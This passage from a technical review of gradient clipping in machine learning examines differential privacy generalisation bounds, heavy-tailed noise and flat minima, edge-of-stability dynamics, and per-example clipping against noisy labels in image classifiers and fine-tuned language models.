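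The argument works for any loss between 0 and 1, including the error rate, which is neither smooth nor Lipschitz. Under pure differential privacy, the expected population risk is also at most e^ε times the expected training loss. With ε = 1, for example, an expected training loss of 0.05 guarantees an expected population risk of at most 0.14.

The limit e^ε − 1 quickly becomes useless as ε grows. For pure privacy, also applying the privacy condition to the complement of each event gives a better limit, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which never exceeds 1 (own calculation).

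| ε | e^ε − 1 | (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 19 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 2,980 | 0.999 |

Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, propose reporting results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8. The simple limit gives no information at any of these values, and even the better one gives little at ε = 3 and above.

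### Why random batches help

A step can reveal something about an example only if the example is in the batch. Suppose DP-SGD draws each example into the batch at random with probability q, and nobody outside sees the draw. A step that is (ε, δ)-private for the examples in the batch is then

(ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), qδ)

private for the whole training set, a formula that Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) use in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*. In the example, q is 256/60,000, or 0.43%, so a step with ε = 1 counts as only 0.0073. This requires genuine random sampling. Ordinary training usually shuffles the data and cuts it into batches, and the formula doesn't cover that.

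Random sampling also makes the information bound usable. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (Wang, Gao and Calmon, 2021) starts from Bu and colleagues' refinement of Xu and Raginsky's theorem. Under this refinement, the gap is at most √2·R times the average of √I(W; zᵢ), where I(W; zᵢ) is the information that the weights W contain about the single example zᵢ.

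For DP-SGD, each appearance of an example in a batch reveals at most 1/(2m²) about it, even to someone who knows the batches. For someone who doesn't, each step reveals at most q²(e^(1/m²) − 1). The second figure gives

gap ≤ R·q·√(2T(e^(1/m²) − 1))

The table applies these limits to the same ten-epoch run (own calculation).

| What the noise has to hide | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| The gradient of the whole batch | 23 |
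| One example's gradient, batches known | 1.4 |
| One example's gradient, random batches unknown | 0.17 |

The threshold is still absent. But n is back, since for a fixed number of epochs the last bound shrinks as 1/√n.

Calculating the limit from ε would lose most of this. A standard accounting method, which adds up the privacy loss over all the steps, gives the run an ε of about 1.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (own calculation), so the limit e^ε − 1 + δ is about 2. It is this loose because a single pair (ε, δ) has to cover very unlikely outcomes that matter for privacy but hardly affect the average loss.

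Wang and colleagues derive generalisation bounds for single-pass DP-SGD that use the measured variance of the gradients instead of the clipping threshold. These bounds can differ between data sets, unlike a privacy guarantee, which has to hold for all of them. In their experiments with Langevin dynamics, a related bound was higher for networks trained on wrong labels and fell as networks became wider, as the real generalisation gap does. They concede that the bounds may be too large to be useful.

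The DP-SGD bounds also include a factor that accounts for later noise hiding the influence of earlier examples. This factor requires the weights to stay within a bounded region, and it is noticeable only if that region is tiny. With a gradient limit of 1 and noise of size 1, the influence of an early example fades by about 5% per step if the region is two learning rates wide, but by only two parts in a billion per step if it is ten learning rates wide (own calculation).

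### The cost in test accuracy

The noise that keeps the gap small also makes learning harder. Its total length is about √d·mc/B. In the ten-epoch example, the noise has length 4.3c for a model with a million parameters, while the averaged gradient can't be longer than c (own calculation). The noise partly averages out over many steps, but it still hinders larger models more.

CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark for measuring how much accuracy private training loses. Mokhtari and colleagues doubt that its everyday images resemble the medical data that people want to protect, but they recommend it for measuring how far private training lags when the model starts from scratch. In Rao and colleagues' comparison, DP-SGD reaches a test accuracy of about 56% at ε = 1, while ordinary training reaches more than 95% and random guessing would reach 10%. The gap between training and test accuracy is presumably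 small for the private model, but the ordinary model is far more accurate on new images, however large its own gap.

Rao and colleagues reach 83% at ε = 1 by adding randomness to the network's output probabilities instead of clipping and perturbing gradients. Their method protects only the images and treats the labels as public, so its guarantee is weaker than DP-SGD's at the same ε.

Language models show a similar loss of performance. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that its developers trained privately from the start. They detected no memorised training text but acknowledge that the model is less capable than non-private ones. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the factual writing from privately trained models was correct.

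| Topics | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | VaultGemma 1B (private) | GPT-2 1.5B (not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Science | 50.4% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| From the pretraining data | 26.6% | 22.0% | 17.6% |

On science, the private VaultGemma scored only 0.4 percentage points higher than GPT-2, a model from 2019. VaultGemma may differ from Gemma 3 in other ways besides privacy, so the noise may not explain the whole difference in their scores.

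### Convergence with a fixed threshold

The threshold cancels from the generalisation bound, but it still affects how well the model trains. A threshold that grows like T^(1/α), as in the earlier reliability guarantees for heavy-tailed noise, would harm training here because the privacy noise grows with the threshold. For a tail index of α = 1.5 and 50,000 steps, DP-SGD would add about 1,360 times as much noise as with a threshold at the scale of the gradient noise.

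Khah and colleagues analysed DP-SGD with any fixed clipping threshold and one example per step. For smooth convex losses, they prove that with high probability the training error falls as T^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, until it reaches a floor. With α = 1.5, a growing threshold gives the slower rate T^(−1/3), but the error has no floor if no privacy noise is added.

The floor has two parts. Write D for the distance from the starting point to the minimum, σ for the scale of the gradient noise and β for the smoothness constant. If c is above 4βD, the clipping bias contributes about

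D·σ^α/c^(α−1)

and the privacy noise contributes at least about

D·c·√d/ε

ignoring logarithms. Raising the threshold reduces the bias but increases the noise. The best threshold in this range is the larger of 4βD and a value that shrinks as the model grows, so for large models it is the lowest that the range allows. Longer training doesn't lower the noise part, because a longer run needs more noise at every step for the same ε.

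These formulas assume that each step uses a new example and that random sampling adds no privacy. If training samples from a fixed set of n examples, the factor √d/ε becomes √d/(nε). With a million parameters, 50,000 examples and ε = 1, it falls from 1,000 to 0.02. But the noise formula used for this result applies only to runs on the order of εn² steps or more, or 2.5 billion single-example steps in this case (own calculation). For non-convex losses, Khah and colleagues prove a similar result for the squared gradient norm, again with a floor that depends on the threshold.

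## Heavy-tailed noise, clipping and flat minima

A neural network's loss has many minima, and two with the same training loss can perform differently on new data. Many researchers believe that flat minima, around which the loss rises slowly, tend to generalise better than sharp ones. Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021), in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-Tailed Noise*, proved that clipping can keep training out of narrow minima almost entirely if the gradient noise is heavy-tailed. In that case, clipping would change the solution that training finds.

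### How training leaves a basin

The basin of a minimum is the region from which gradient descent with tiny, noiseless steps leads to that minimum. Its half-width r is the distance from the minimum to the nearest edge. Gradient noise sometimes carries the parameters over the edge into another basin. A single huge error can do this when the noise is heavy-tailed. Normal noise needs a long run of errors in the same direction, and the waiting time for such an escape grows exponentially as the learning rate falls.

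Clipping limits the length of each jump to ηc, so leaving the basin takes at least

l = r/(ηc), rounded up

jumps. With ηc = 0.6, a basin of half-width 0.5 takes one jump and a basin of half-width 1 takes two. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of steps before training leaves is of order

(1/η)^(1 + (α − 1)l)

where α is the tail index of the noise. The formula follows from two probabilities. The chance of an error larger than u falls like u^(−α), and an error must be around 1/η to move the parameters by a distance of around 1. Such an error therefore has a probability of order η^α at each step. If the jump falls short of the edge, gradient descent pulls the parameters back to the minimum within about 1/η steps. The next jump has to come before then, which has a probability of about (1/η)·η^α = η^(α−1). An exit that needs l jumps thus has a probability of order η^α·η^((α−1)(l−1)) at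 each step, and the waiting time is one divided by this.

The table gives the formula's results for the two basins with ηc = 0.6 and α = 1.5, leaving out constant factors. The last column is based on the assumption that training alternates between the two basins (own calculation).

| Learning rate | Steps to leave, half-width 0.5 | Steps to leave, half-width 1 | Share of time in the wide basin |
|---|---|---|---|
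| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 32,000 | 1 million | 97% |
| 0.0001 | 1 million | 100 million | 99% |

Without clipping, one jump can take training out of either basin. Training then stays in the wide basin only 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 times as long as in the narrow one, whatever the learning rate, so it spends about 74% of its time in the wide one. Clipping barely affects escapes from the narrow basin, which still take one jump, but it greatly delays escapes from the wide one.

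Wang and colleagues simulated this on a loss with one parameter and four minima, two with a half-width of about 0.2 and two with about 0.6. The noise had α = 1.2 and the cap was 0.5. Clipped runs spent almost all their time near the two wide minima, while unclipped runs kept visiting all four. Runs with normally distributed noise never left the narrow basin where they started, with or without clipping. The measured exit times from one of the wide basins also grew as the formula predicts, with exponents of 1.2 without clipping, 1.4 when leaving took two jumps and 1.6 when it took three.

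### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem of Wang and colleagues covers a loss with one parameter and finitely many separate minima, with training confined to a bounded interval. The noise has the same distribution at every step and point, with mean zero and power-law tails in both directions. Training must also be able to get from any basin to any other by moves that each take no more jumps than the minimum needed to leave the current basin. Otherwise the result holds only within each group of connected basins. For example, if a basin's edges are 0.6 away on the left and 0.9 away on the right, two jumps of up to 0.5 can cross either edge, but two jumps of up to 0.4 can cross only the left one.

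The cap ηc has to stay fixed as η goes to zero, so the threshold c must grow as the learning rate falls. Engineers usually fix c instead. With c = 1 and η = 0.01, each step is at most 0.01 long, so leaving a basin of half-width 0.5 takes at least 50 jumps. If the formula still applied, this would take about 10⁵² steps for α = 1.5 (own calculation). Training would in practice never leave such a basin, even if it were narrower than the others, so a low threshold can trap training in a poor minimum.

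The exit formula depends on a basin's width but not its depth, so under the theorem, training settles in the widest basins even if their training loss is higher than elsewhere. A smaller generalisation gap in those basins might not make up for the higher training loss.

The 2021 paper extends the exit-time formula to many parameters, but only for exit from a single region. Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, extended the whole result to many parameters, including the claim that clipped training spends almost all its time in the widest basins. Their theorem allows the scale of the noise to vary with the parameters. It measures a basin's width by the minimum number of capped jumps needed to leave it, with gradient descent moving the parameters between jumps. They also proved that unclipped training visits all the minima.

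The extended theorem still requires isolated minima and noise in every direction at every point, but large networks often have connected sets of minima. Wang and colleagues had simulated a two-parameter problem in which one minimum was a line segment, and clipping again greatly reduced the time spent in the small basins. This result may not carry over to networks with millions of parameters.

### Experiments on image classifiers

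Wang and colleagues then trained three image classifiers and tested their gradient noise for heavy tails at the beginning, middle and end of training. All four diagnostic methods suggested that the tails were lighter than any power law, so the researchers added heavy tails themselves. At each step they estimated the gradient noise as the difference between a small-batch gradient and a large-batch gradient, and multiplied it by a heavy-tailed random number (α = 1.4). They added the result to a small-batch gradient and clipped the whole step. They dropped the added noise for the last 5,000 steps so that training could settle.

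The tasks were FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing, with only 1,200 training images, 200 of them randomly labelled), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The sharpness in the table is the average change in training loss after perturbing every trained parameter with normal noise of standard deviation 0.01. The two versions of the method differ only in whether the noise estimate reuses the batch that supplies the ordinary gradient. All figures are averages over five runs.

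| Method | FashionMNIST: accuracy | Sharpness | SVHN: accuracy | Sharpness | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-batch SGD | 68.7% | 0.032 | 82.9% | 0.694 | 69.4% | 2.043 |
| Small-batch SGD | 69.2% | 0.008 | 85.9% | 0.037 | 74.4% | 0.050 |
| Small-batch SGD, clipped | 68.8% | 0.009 | 85.9% | 0.041 | 74.4% | 0.039 |
| Added noise, unclipped | 64.4% | 0.047 | 38.9% | 0.012 | 40.5% | 2.046 |
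| Added noise, clipped (separate batches) | 69.5% | 0.003 | 88.4% | 0.002 | 75.7% | 0.024 |
| Added noise, clipped (same batch) | 70.1% | 0.002 | 88.4% | 0.005 | 75.9% | 0.037 |

Clipping alone did not improve test accuracy, and heavy-tailed noise alone ruined training, even with a lower learning rate and more steps. Together they improved accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points and usually gave flatter solutions. The gain is clear on SVHN but close to the run-to-run variation on FashionMNIST. Combining them requires computing a gradient over 1,000 or more examples at every step, in addition to the usual gradient over 100.

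With data augmentation and a falling learning rate, the method raised accuracy from 89.5% to 90.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 56.3% to 65.4% on CIFAR-100 with a VGG16 classifier. The CIFAR-100 baseline is weak, since ordinary training of a VGG16 reached 72.2% in Wang and Mao's comparison runs.

Wang and Rhee repeated the first three experiments and got similar accuracies, except for the erratic runs with unclipped noise. They also tried the method with Adam on wide residual networks, a stronger type of image classifier. They followed each Adam step with an extra clipped step that used heavy-tailed noise. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.1 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-100.

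This comparison doesn't show that heavy tails caused the gain. The extra step is a kind of SGD step on new batches, and Wang and Rhee did not report runs with that step but without the added heavy tails. Adam may also be a weak baseline for these networks. Wang and Rhee's best result on CIFAR-10 was 95.1%. Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues reached 97.2%, though under different settings, with a wide residual network trained by SGD with momentum in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021).

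### Is real gradient noise heavy-tailed?

The theory explains what ordinary clipping does only if ordinary gradient noise is heavy-tailed. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, reported heavy tails in every common architecture they tested. They modelled the noise with α-stable distributions, which are normal at α = 2 and have infinite variance when α < 2. They suggested that the jumps caused by this noise move SGD from narrow minima to wider ones.

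*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) disputes that gradient noise is heavy-tailed. It proves that the noise has finite variance for natural images, and reports that most of the noise it measured passed a standard test for normality. It also finds that the noise becomes normal when the batches are large enough.

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the noise. *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) points out that Şimşekli and colleagues pooled the noise of many parameters in one mini-batch, which can make the noise look heavy-tailed even when no single parameter's noise is. For example, if one parameter has normal noise of size 1 and another has normal noise of size 100, their combined histogram has a sharp peak and long tails. The 2023 paper therefore measured each parameter separately over many mini-batches,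 and still found that heavy-tailed distributions, with a different α for each parameter, fitted best.

The evidence for heavy-tailed noise is stronger in language models. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (2026) calls it a prominent feature of language model training. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found heavy tails when training nanoGPT, a small language model, on web text. But Wang and Rhee tested their method only on image classifiers, where the evidence that heavy tails occur naturally is weakest.

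The nanoGPT experiment also raises a problem for the theory, because the size of the noise was proportional to the size of the gradient. If this holds at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, the noise disappears there and can't push training out of the basin. The noise also disappears if the model fits every training example exactly. Wang and Rhee's theorem doesn't cover either case because it assumes there is noise everywhere.

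Moderately heavy tails would not help much either. With α = 3 and η = 0.001, leaving a basin takes around 10⁹ steps if one jump is enough and 10¹⁵ if two are needed (own calculation). Wang and Rhee acknowledge that training can take prohibitively long when the tails are too light, which is one reason they add noise.

### Does flatness predict performance on new data?

The usual argument for flat minima is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, and a shift raises the loss less where the surface is flat. Suppose the training loss is ½λw² near a minimum at w = 0, and the minimum for new data is at w = 0.1. The trained model then has an excess loss on new data of 0.005 if the curvature λ is 1, and 0.5 if λ is 100. Wang and Rhee cite a growing body of experiments, in vision, language and other areas, in which methods designed to find flat minima do better on new data. Information-theoretic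 bounds with imagined noise are also tighter around flat solutions.

But the curvature depends on how the model is parameterised. For example, a model that multiplies its input by w₁w₂ and is trained with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has minima at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The two make identical predictions, but the largest curvature is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second (own calculation). The sharpness measure in the table above has the same flaw. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues made this objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). Wang and Rhee accept that many sharpness measures have this problem, and that the link between sharpness and generalisation depends on the data and the task.

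Width in the theorem's sense also differs from flatness, because a basin with distant edges can have a steep, narrow bottom. The experiments measure the loss close to the solution, not the distance to the edge, so they don't directly test whether clipping led training to wider basins.

The measurements also don't always support the hypothesis that flatter minima generalise better. When Wang and Rhee repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, the same-batch version of their method had a sharpness of 0.060 and an accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 0.039 and 74.5% for plain SGD. The sharper solution was apparently more accurate, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A model that has learned little can also have a very flat loss. In the 2021 runs on SVHN, unclipped noise gave a flatter solution than plain SGD but an accuracy of only 38.9%.

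### Clipping at the edge of stability

Flatness can also come from the learning rate, without heavy-tailed noise. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that many networks trained with full-batch gradient descent at first follow nearly the same path as they would with infinitely small steps. Their sharpness, here the largest curvature in any direction, often rises until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges when the sharpness is above this value. The networks' sharpness then stays near 2/η, a regime called the edge of stability.

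When the sharpness S exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, training becomes unstable, but the instability partly corrects itself. The parameters swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the swings grow. A swing of size x adds about ½Sx² to the loss, so steps that lower the average loss over the swing also reduce S. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) describes sharpness falling in spurts whenever the swings grow large. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) suggests that higher learning rates may improve generalisation because they force training into flatter regions. Raising η from 0.1 to 0.2, for example, lowers the limit on S from 20 to 10.

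Large swings may be useful in themselves. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) studied catapults, in which the loss rises sharply and then falls as training reaches a flatter region. With the same computing budget, learning rates high enough to cause catapults often gave the best test performance. *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) also argues that instabilities can improve generalisation.

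Clipping could lead to flatter or sharper minima. Gilmer and colleagues found that clipping and gradually increasing the learning rate let some models train at higher learning rates, and therefore in flatter regions. In their experiments with SGD with momentum, successful training stayed in regions where the sharpness S was at most about 2/η, with η the learning rate.

On the other hand, clipping limits the swings that push the sharpness down. For example, the loss 15w² has a curvature of 30, which is above the stability limit of 20 for η = 0.1. From w = 0.05, unclipped training moves to −0.1, 0.2 and −0.4, doubling the swing at each step. In a network, such swings would eventually push training towards a flatter region. With a clipping threshold of c = 1, training moves between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. The push towards flatness grows with the square of the swing, so after three steps it is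 64 times weaker with clipping (own calculation). A low threshold might therefore let training stay at a point too sharp for unclipped training.

Clipping doesn't always remove the instability. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) clipped full-batch gradients at a norm of 0.25 to keep training stable, and still reported spikes in the loss.

The threshold also changes the effective learning rate, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. Gilmer and colleagues examined an earlier result in which a DenseNet image classifier, clipped at 1, reached 93.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The typical gradient norm was about 5, so clipping had cut the effective learning rate to about a fifth. When they raised the threshold to 6, accuracy rose to 94.65%.

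Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, measured curvature with and without per-example clipping. Zeroth-order training estimates the slope in a random direction from the loss at two nearby points instead of computing gradients. With this method, the sum of the curvatures in all directions, rather than the largest one, settles near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In an image classifier trained from scratch on part of CIFAR-10, the sum settled at about 4,000 without clipping and 2,000 with it. The clipped run had twice the learning rate, which is enough to explain its flatter solution. It took a million steps to settle, while the unclipped run took 250,000.

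Classifiers that started from weights pretrained on another image collection did not settle at 2/η. The sum of the curvatures fell from about 17,500 to 7,500 without clipping and from above 16,000 to about 6,000 with it. Gollapudi and colleagues suspect that pretrained models already start in flat basins. If so, clipping has less influence on which basin the model ends up in during fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues compared small-batch SGD with and without clipping at the same learning rate, 0.05. Clipping raised the average sharpness slightly on FashionMNIST and SVHN and lowered it on CIFAR-10, and the test accuracies were almost the same. When Wang and Rhee repeated the experiment, the clipped solution on CIFAR-10 was sharper than the unclipped one. The clipping thresholds were high, at gradient norms of 5 and 20, so these runs don't show what happens when clipping acts on most steps.

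## Per-example clipping, noisy labels and hard examples

Per-example clipping shortens the longest gradients most, so it changes how much each example contributes to a step relative to the others, whereas batch clipping scales all the contributions equally. Per-example clipping can therefore change which examples the model fits, even without heavy-tailed noise or narrow basins.

### Clipping as a change of weights

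Clipping an example's gradient g to norm c multiplies it by min(1, c/‖g‖). Suppose that 90 examples in a batch of 100 have gradients of norm 1 and the other ten have gradients of norm 20. Clipping to c = 1 reduces those ten examples' share of the sum of the gradient norms from 69% to 10%, which is their share of the batch.

For a linear model, as the section on stability mentioned, this reweighting amounts to training on a different loss, such as the Huber loss for regression. For classification, let the label y be 1 or −1 and let z = y⟨w, x⟩ be the margin, which is positive when the model w classifies the features x correctly. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), and its gradient has norm

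‖x‖/(1 + e^z)

The loss at margin z has steepness 1/(1 + e^z), and clipping the gradient to norm c caps this steepness at c/‖x‖. A loss with constant steepness is a straight line, so the clipped gradient is the exact gradient of a loss that follows the logistic curve for well-classified examples and continues as a straight line for the rest. With c = 1 and ‖x‖ = 10, this loss is straight below z = 2.2, the margin at which the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%.

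Menon, Rawat and colleagues proved this equivalence between clipping and a modified loss for linear models trained on one example at a time, in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (2020). Per-example clipping extends it to larger batches, since each example keeps its own modified loss. Batch clipping has no such loss, because each example's weight depends on the other examples in the batch.

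### Why a straight tail does not stop wrong labels

Menon and colleagues proved that capping each example's influence does not, in general, protect a model from wrong labels. Their result covers symmetric label noise, in which every label has the same chance of being flipped. For any threshold on the steepness of the loss, there is a data set that a linear classifier can separate perfectly until the noise is added, after which the best classifier under the clipped loss does no better than random guessing.

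In a small example of how this can happen (own calculation), all the true labels are positive. A quarter of the examples have the features (1, 0), a quarter have (0.01, 0.05) and half have (0.01, −0.01). The weights (1, 0) classify everything correctly. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the weights that minimise the logistic loss are about (1.4, 13.7), and they misclassify every (0.01, −0.01) example, which is half the clean data.

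The first weight stays near 1.4 because a larger value would increase the loss on the (1, 0) examples with flipped labels. The other examples have tiny features and need large weights for a confident prediction. The (0.01, 0.05) examples push the second weight up more strongly than the (0.01, −0.01) examples push it down, and the first weight is too small to compensate. Per-example clipping with c = 0.1 reduces the loss on the flipped labels and lets the first weight rise to 4.2, but the second is still 13.4 and the same half of the data is misclassified. The clipped loss still grows without limit along its linear tail, so enough wrong labels can keep a weight small.

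Menon and colleagues therefore proposed a loss that levels off. The usual classification loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the training label. Its slope with respect to p has size 1/p, and they cap that slope at a constant τ > 1:

loss = −ln p if p > 1/τ, and 1 + ln τ − τp otherwise

This partially Huberised loss can't exceed 1 + ln τ, which is 3.3 for τ = 10. It differs most from ordinary clipping when the model gives a label a very low probability p. If p = 0.001, the ordinary loss has a gradient of size 0.999 with respect to the network's output for that label. Clipping reduces this to 0.1 if the threshold is 0.1, while the partially Huberised loss with τ = 10 reduces it to 0.01 (own calculation). Symmetric noise can provably do only limited damage under this loss, in the sense that the best model for clean data also has a bounded excess loss on noisy data.

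They then trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on data with randomly changed labels. The table gives accuracy on test images with correct labels.

| Data and method | No wrong labels | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary loss | 92.4% | 72.4% | 61.4% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary loss with clipping | 88.3% | 68.7% | 56.7% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10, partially Huberised loss | 91.6% | 88.6% | 83.6% | 72.2% |
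| CIFAR-100, ordinary loss | 66.6% | 49.7% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary loss with clipping | 28.8% | 20.6% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-100, partially Huberised loss | 66.2% | 56.2% | 44.4% | 18.5% |

The new loss is clearly better than the ordinary one when labels are wrong. On CIFAR-100, generalised cross-entropy, an existing robust loss, did better still, with 52.0% at 40% noise. The clipping results are a poor test, however, because they used batch clipping at a fixed threshold of 0.1. The fall from 66.6% to 28.8% on correctly labelled CIFAR-100 suggests that this threshold slowed training too much. A tuned threshold, or per-example clipping, might have done better.

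Menon and colleagues also note that their theorem describes a worst case for linear models, and that neural networks on ordinary data are unlikely to fail so badly. Later work has mostly accepted their conclusion and looked for other quantities to clip. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) again clips the gradient with respect to the predicted probabilities. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) clips the network's raw outputs, which also bounds the loss. On CIFAR-10 with wrong labels that depend on the image, this raised test accuracy from 68.36% to 86.60%.

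### Fine-tuning from loss values alone

The most detailed study of per-example clipping without privacy noise is by Gollapudi and colleagues, whose curvature measurements appeared in the previous section. They mainly fine-tune language models with the zeroth-order training described there, which uses much less memory because it needs no backpropagation. At each step, the method draws a random direction u with one normally distributed entry per parameter and estimates the slope of each example's loss along u. It then moves the parameters downhill along u by the learning rate times the average slope.

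Per-example clipping here limits each slope, which is a single number, to the range from −c to c. For a random u, the slope of an example with gradient g is normally distributed with standard deviation ‖g‖. Gollapudi and colleagues prove that, on average over u, clipping multiplies the example's gradient by the probability that its slope falls inside the range:

2Φ(c/‖g‖) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The weight is 0.68 when ‖g‖ = c, 0.38 when ‖g‖ = 2c and 0.08 when ‖g‖ = 10c. Ordinary per-example clipping would give 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so the two rules are similar, but the zeroth-order one is smoother and starts to act before the gradient norm reaches the threshold.

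When c is far below the gradient norms, the weight is about 0.8c/‖g‖, so every example contributes a vector of about the same length, 0.8c, regardless of the size of its gradient. The threshold c and the learning rate η then affect the average step only through their product, so halving one and doubling the other should change little.

The experiments bear this out. Gollapudi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, on four text-classification tasks, using at most 512 training examples per class and 10,000 steps. For thresholds of 100 and below, the best learning rate always satisfied

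ηc = 0.0005

The best accuracy averaged over the four tasks was 86.4%, at c = 5. OPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, showed the same inverse relationship when classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where it reached 92.8%.

One of the RoBERTa tasks was SNLI, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A run with η = 0.0001 and c = 500 was unstable and ended at about 33%, the level of random guessing. With η = 0.000001 and c = 5, training was stable but so slow that accuracy ended between 49% and 57%. In single runs, clipped training with ηc = 0.0005 reached 83.2%, compared with 80.7% for the best unclipped run. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 82.6% to 83.0% with clipping and 80.9% without, a gain of about two percentage points.

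Other ways of limiting outliers didn't produce this gain. Clipping the batch's average gradient reached 81.1% on average, as expected, since it doesn't change how the examples are weighted. Replacing the few most extreme gradients in each batch with the nearest remaining ones also reached 81.1%.

### A different solution with a higher loss

Gollapudi and colleagues argue that clipping leads to a different solution rather than to the same one faster, though their evidence varies in strength.

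Distance from the starting weights is the weakest evidence. Clipped runs ended between 85 and 105 away, and unclipped runs between 52 and 58. But with 355 million parameters, random directions are almost at right angles, so the distance is close to the square root of the sum of the squared step lengths (own calculation). The clipped runs used higher learning rates and took longer steps, which could explain the difference even if they weren't heading somewhere else.

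They also averaged the outputs of pairs of models, which usually improves accuracy if the models make different mistakes. Averaging a clipped and an unclipped model helped, but averaging two clipped models with different thresholds did not. Those two clipped runs used the same random seed and had the same ηc, so they took nearly the same steps. Averaging two clipped models with different seeds did help. The test shows that clipped and unclipped models make different predictions, but so do two runs of the same method.

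The losses are the best evidence that clipping does more than speed up training. If speed were the only effect, the unclipped model would have the higher training loss, but on SNLI it reached 0.45, compared with 0.70 for the model clipped at c = 10. The clipped model also had a higher test loss, yet it was more accurate on both training and test data. This fits the theory, since the reweighted gradients generally don't cancel at the minimum of the original loss, as in the three-point example.

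One model can have both a higher loss and a higher accuracy than another because loss depends on confidence and accuracy doesn't. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 examples right, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on those and 0.15 on the other 20. Its average loss is 0.56. Model B gets 83 right, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.98 on those and 0.01 on the other 17. Its average loss is 0.80 (own calculation), which is higher because model B is nearly certain even when it is wrong.

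The clipped models were overconfident. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into 15 groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On SNLI it was 0.021 for the unclipped model, 0.107 with c = 50 and 0.137 with c = 10. A confident mistake produces a large gradient that pushes the model to be more cautious, and clipping shrinks that gradient. Someone who needs only the most likely label may prefer the clipped model, but someone who relies on its probabilities, for example to decide which cases to send to a person, may not.

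None of this affects the generalisation gap. Gollapudi and colleagues compared training and test results and found "no difference in generalization between the two regimes". Elsewhere they credit the accuracy gain to better generalisation, but they can only mean higher test accuracy, since training accuracy rose as well.

The gain also nearly disappeared with ordinary gradients. With first-order SGD on SNLI, the best accuracy was 87.8% without clipping, 88.2% with per-example clipping and 88.6% with batch clipping. These differences may be chance, because each figure comes from a single run. The standard error reported for unclipped zeroth-order training implies that runs differ by about 0.8 points (own calculation). All three accuracies are well above the 83.2% reached by clipped zeroth-order training. Gollapudi and colleagues suggest that clipping helps more in the zeroth-order case because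 it also limits the noise from the random directions, which allows much higher learning rates.

Per-example clipping of ordinary gradients may matter more when a model is trained from scratch. Nobile and Grohs report that it outperformed both SGD with momentum and standard clipping when they trained AlexNet on CIFAR-100, even after counting the extra computing time.

### Wrong labels and hard examples in SNLI

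To find out which examples clipping down-weights, Gollapudi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some SNLI training examples. With 30% of the labels wrong, test accuracy was 73.7% with clipping and 68.1% without. The mislabelled examples had larger gradients and exceeded the clipping threshold more often. When half of the labels were wrong, clipping no longer improved accuracy, because correctly labelled examples exceeded the threshold about as often as mislabelled ones.

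This is consistent with the theorem of Menon and colleagues that clipping can't guarantee protection against wrong labels. Here clipping gave some protection on one data set, but it was far from complete, since the clipped model reached about 83% with the original labels.

The original SNLI labels contain mistakes too. Gollapudi and colleagues tested whether these mistakes explain the gain from clipping by training an unclipped model, ranking the training examples by their loss, and training a new unclipped model without the highest-loss examples. Accuracy was highest when they dropped the top 10%. Clipped training on the full data did slightly better, without a second training run or a choice of how much to drop. The result was similar on the film reviews.

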